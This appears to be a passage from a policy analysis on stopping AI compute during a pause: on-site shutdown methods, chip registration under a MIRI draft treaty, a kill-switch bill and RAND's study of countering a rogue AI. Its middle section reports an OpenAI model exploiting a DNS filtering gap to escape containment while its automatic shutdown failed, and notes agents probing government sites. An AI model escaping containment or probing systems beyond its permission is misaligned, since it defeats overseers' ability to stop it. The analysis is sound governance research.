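In a full halt, frontier AI development would stop except on the chips that escaped the halt. A holder of 200,000 H100e would then have the world's largest AI programme. It could match the biggest known training runs of 2026 in about six months, and later improvements in algorithms would let it go further.

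Such a holder would have no competitors, so it could train more slowly and use far fewer chips. Eighty thousand H100e could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in a year, and 20,000 could do it in four. If algorithms had improved threefold a year for three years before the run began, about 3,000 H100e could get the same result in a year. If they had improved 1.5-fold a year, it would take about 23,000.

Defence would also be harder if the halt extended to using existing models, because the people who obeyed it would lose their best tools for finding and fixing security flaws, while anyone with a hidden server and a downloaded model would keep theirs.

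The legacy share that Gomes relies on is therefore a reasonable measure when most of the world keeps training and wants to stay ahead of a violator. But in a full halt, Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, are right to look at the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If one holder had tens of thousands of them, that would already be too many, even though it is only about a tenth of one per cent of today's stock.

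## Stopping chips that have no off-switch of their own

Premise 4, that nobody can stop legacy chips in other ways, is false when the chips are in a known building and the staff there are willing to turn them off. The premise gets closer to the truth as the chips become harder to find and their holder becomes less willing to help.

### Five ways to stop a chip from outside

The times below are rough estimates for a site with 100,000 H100s, counted from the moment somebody decides to act.

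| Method | Who has to cooperate | Time needed | How outsiders could check | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator command | The company running the chips | Seconds to hours | Only with access to the company's systems | Nothing, if the operator picks the right jobs |
| Suspending a cloud account | The cloud company | Minutes | From the cloud company's records | Everything that customer runs there |
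| Cutting main and backup power | The grid company and somebody on site | Minutes to days | Electricity data and heat images from satellites | The whole building |
| Unplugging servers | Staff on site, or police who can get in | Hours | Inspectors and cameras | Any other work on those servers |
| Removing the chips | The same people, plus somewhere to put the chips | Weeks | Counting and guarding the chips | The same work, for longer |

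An operator command is usually the fastest and most selective way to stop these chips. Software already assigns their work, so the operator can cancel one job and leave the rest running. But the operator can restart the job just as easily. Outsiders might see the site's power use fall without knowing which jobs had stopped.

When a dangerous user rents chips from a cloud company, the company can cut off access by suspending the account, without the user's consent. But the big AI developers rent from several cloud companies, so an order to only one could leave copies of a model running at the others.

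Cutting the electricity is difficult because data centres have backup power and a sudden drop in demand can disturb the grid. When the grid supply fails, batteries take over at once and diesel generators usually start within a minute, often with enough fuel on site for a day or more. In July 2024, a power line fault in Northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power almost simultaneously. Demand on the grid suddenly fell by about 1,500 megawatts, and operators had to bring the voltage back down. Colossus 2, the largest AI site, probably has about 1,300 megawatts of computing equipment, so disconnecting it without warning could cause a similar disturbance.

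Some AI sites also generate their own power, as xAI has done with gas turbines in Memphis. A complete cut therefore needs somebody on site to stop the generators, or to press the emergency button that many data centres have for cutting all power to a room. The Brown University white paper found that American officials have no quick legal way to order this. At a site that also hosts ordinary cloud services, a power cut might take down a hospital's records or a bank's payment system too.

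Unplugging the servers avoids most of that damage but takes more work. With eight chips to a server, 100,000 H100s fill 12,500 servers. If each takes a minute to unplug, 50 people would need about four hours. Removing them is much slower, because each server weighs about 130 kilograms. If two people need half an hour to remove and load one, 50 such teams would need about 16 eight-hour shifts. But removal keeps the owner from simply switching the chips back on, which matters more than speed in a pause meant to last for years.

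A pause on training could still let the chips do other work. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on the connections between chips especially promising. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but give the group only a slow link to the outside. The link would be fast enough to send text to users but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a larger training run. This needs only minor changes to existing equipment, though inspectors would need access to the site and would have to keep watching the cables.

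### OpenAI's failed shutdown and its 35-second system

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. It used the gap to contact an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. A monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it manually.

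OpenAI wanted to stop this model and controlled the computers it was running on, but stopping it took nearly three hours. Most on-chip switches would still have been slower. Petrie's expiring licences last for days, so refusing to renew them would probably have taken longer.

OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and the use of its most capable models with tools. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI planned to start a new training run rather than resume training the model that had escaped.

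In November the company described a faster system. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now runs offline, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet anyway. The model stops producing output within 35 seconds after someone orders a research job to halt.

Those 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and that a run stops if staff cannot clear the alert in that time. Most of the delay is therefore likely to come before the order. The monitoring also takes a lot of computing, roughly 20% of the amount used to run the monitored models.

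This is still the best example of a working halt on legacy chips. But it covers only jobs that OpenAI runs itself, so it could not stop a copy of a model that had reached somebody else's computers. A rival government would also have to trust OpenAI's claim that the halted job had not restarted.

### The American bill

Ted Lieu's bill of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to use such controls. The bill covers models that cost $100 million or more to train and allows fines of up to $20 million a day, according to *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026).

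$100 million buys about 6 × 10^25 FLOP at the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour for an H100, if the chips run at 40% of their peak speed. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek-R1 would have cost about $6.5 million. A rule with a $100 million threshold would miss many capable models unless it also counted spending on experiments and salaries. It would also be of little use against an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded, because the developer cannot shut down their copies.

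The maximum fine is large, but OpenAI was expected to spend about $25 million a day on computing for research and development in 2025. A company that thought a model was worth billions might decide to pay the fine for a few days while it argued in court.

The bill also exempts incidents during red-teaming, when testers try to make a model misbehave. Depending on how the law defined red-teaming, this could exempt an escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face hack in July.

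### Gathering chips into registered sites

Every method except a voluntary command depends on knowing where the chips are. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would therefore ban clusters of more than 16 H100e outside declared, monitored sites. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on a task together or are linked at more than 25 gigabits per second. The limit also applies to the chips' total memory, so that nobody can evade it with slow chips that have a lot of memory.

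The agreement would also forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Developers could continue training a model that existed before the agreement, but for no more than 10^23 FLOP.

The draft also has a timetable for finding the chips, starting with the largest clusters:

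| Cluster size in H100e | Authorities monitor it by | Time the smallest such cluster needs for 10^24 FLOP | What happens to the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | Usually stay where they are, with monitoring |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | Stay if inspectors can secure the site |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 117 days | Move to a secured site |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 2 years | Move to a secured site |
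| Up to 16 | Never | Over 2 years | Stay with their owners, unmonitored |

(The training times assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which makes them about two and a half times shorter than those in the previous section.)

Under these deadlines, the smallest cluster in each band would come under monitoring just before it could finish a forbidden run, but larger clusters in the same band could finish well before the deadline. A cluster of 9,000 H100s could finish in about 31 hours, more than eight days before its deadline. Scher and colleagues would narrow this gap by having governments track clusters above 1,000 H100e before the agreement takes effect.

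The timetable also conflicts with the agreement, which gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the limit. Two years seems more realistic for small clusters. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100e. They are unsure about those with around 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

After registration, countries would update their lists every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, because otherwise an owner could report working chips as broken and hide them.

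Owners could keep ownership of their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could also buy chips outright, subsidise electricity at the monitored sites or pay a lower price for broken chips. If the US government seized chips, the Constitution would require it to pay appropriate compensation.

The cost depends on how many chips are in small clusters, which nobody knows. If small clusters held a tenth of the world's 45 million H100e, buying all of those chips at the price of equivalent new Blackwells would cost about $59 billion to $76 billion. Letting owners retain ownership would be much cheaper, but the chips would still have to be housed somewhere. Running 4.5 million H100e takes about 4 gigawatts, even at the efficiency of the newest sites, and a one-gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so many of the chips would probably have to go into guarded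 storage at first.

Exempting small holdings makes the plan far more practical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the plan would affect very few private individuals. But sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for two compressed copies of the large open-weight model Kimi K2.6. Scher and colleagues accept this because they want to stop new training and consider it infeasible to stop people from using models that are already public. The exemption would not work for a government trying to shut down every copy of a dangerous model.

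Even for training, the exemption would not stay safe for long if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues note that if algorithms improved threefold each year, the size limit would have to fall threefold each year too. A limit of 16 H100e would drop to about five after one year and less than one after three, which would bring some personal computers under the rules. To avoid that, they would also ban the research that produces these improvements.

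*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* proposes a broader but less detailed plan that combines hardware controls, a worldwide registry of chips and their buyers, and legal limits on production and sales. Controlling legacy chips would depend mostly on the registry and the legal limits. The paper's example thresholds are 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster, which is about 100,000 H100s. Inspectors would have far fewer sites to visit than under a limit of 16, but a holder could keep tens of thousands of chips without attracting attention. Experts would revise the thresholds as algorithms improved.

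### Four kinds of holder

Suppose a US cloud company has a million H100-equivalent chips at ten sites. The government knows where the chips are, and American courts have jurisdiction over the company's managers and money. The company could halt selected jobs within minutes, and if it refused, police could enter the buildings. Rival states could verify a longer halt with electricity meters, cameras and site visits. The main obstacles are that the government lacks the legal powers and that a halt would harm other customers. An on-chip off-switch would add little beyond better proof that the company could not restart the chips later.

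A small university cluster of 64 H100s, worth about $2 million, would be over the draft's limit. The authorities would find it through purchase records, and an administrator could turn it off in minutes. If the chips moved to a monitored site, researchers could keep using them remotely, as many already do. The same steps would work for A100s, which would be much harder to retrofit with a firmware switch. But there are many such clusters, and each needs a visit. This one could also complete a forbidden 10^24 FLOP run in about six months, long before its two-year deadline.

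A smuggled batch of 2,000 H100s would draw about 2 megawatts, which would not stand out at a factory. Satellites are of limited use for finding a site this small, and sales records lead only to the last buyer who kept honest records. Scher and colleagues propose finding such chips through informants, surveillance of the black market and sting operations in which police pose as dealers. A government can do this at home, but a sting in another country would raise serious objections about sovereignty.

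Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took roughly 660,000 H100e into China. If searches found 90% of them, 66,000 would remain, or 33 batches of this size. Bringing those together would be hard, but a single holder who did could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about 15 months. Premise 4 is largely true for smuggled chips.

Suppose a government with 500,000 H100e in large data centres refuses to join the agreement. Other countries can see the buildings from space, but they can't give orders to the staff or send in inspectors. They can suspend any chips the state rents abroad and stop selling it new ones. However, at a failure rate of 1% a year, about 95% of its own chips would still work after five years.

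Under the draft agreement, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go further if a state was working towards superintelligence. In November 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, argued that an agreement could succeed without every country if its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This argument is fairly convincing for a state that has few chips when the agreement begins. But a state with 500,000 H100e could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about two months, before sanctions had much effect.

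Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. If the world destroyed its AI chips and the factories that make them, a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to respond. They propose keeping the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, even though others would then have much less warning.

### RAND's study of global options

If a dangerous AI system had already spread to computers in many countries, going from site to site might take too long. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) looked for faster measures that the United States could take alone and that would work worldwide. He considered electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions high above the Earth, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI programs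 that would hunt down the rogue system.

Vermeer concluded that none was likely to be reliable. The pulses might not disable enough equipment, could do enormous damage to power grids and might start a nuclear war. Society depends on the internet, which also has too many alternative routes for a shutdown to be fully effective. Hunter programs are still speculative and could themselves get out of control. He recommends planning and international coordination before a crisis and, most of all, trying to prevent one.

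He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, though he thinks they are likely to be critical parts of an overall strategy, so his paper is not evidence against shutting down individual sites. It suggests that governments have no good global substitute for slowly finding each site. Even shutting down the whole internet would not stop a chip that already had the model and a power supply.

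### Does concentration make on-chip switches unnecessary?

Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and much of it is in very large sites. This is an argument for governments to prepare to shut down a few hundred buildings instead of pursuing switches in chips. The available technology supports this approach. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of data-centre controls "high", meaning that no technological hurdles remain, and that of mechanisms inside the chips "low", a category for ideas without working prototypes.

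Petrie agrees that physical control of data centres is the most straightforward method. But he replies that powerful chips often end up in places with little oversight because of commercial pressure and national strategy, and people there can steal them or use them without permission.

Both are right about different chips. Site-level shutdown could stop most of the world's AI computing power, and for a planned pause it could do so long before any hardware switch was ready. But if the five companies still own 71% of that power, as they did at the end of 2025, shutting down all their chips would leave about 13 million H100e running. That is enough for 40 simultaneous three-month training runs of 10^27 FLOP each, if the holders could connect the chips. The chips that Petrie worries about, though a small part of the total, would be a large part of what was left after a shutdown.

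He identifies a problem, though, that his design cannot solve for legacy chips, because nobody can add his security blocks to a finished chip. The problem will probably get worse as the big cloud companies sell their old chips and these move away from the sites where they are easiest to stop. Registering chips and tracking every resale would be much easier now, while a few large owners still have most of them.

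An off-switch on new chips would add the least at a site like Colossus 2 and the most on chips exported to places where inspectors have little access.
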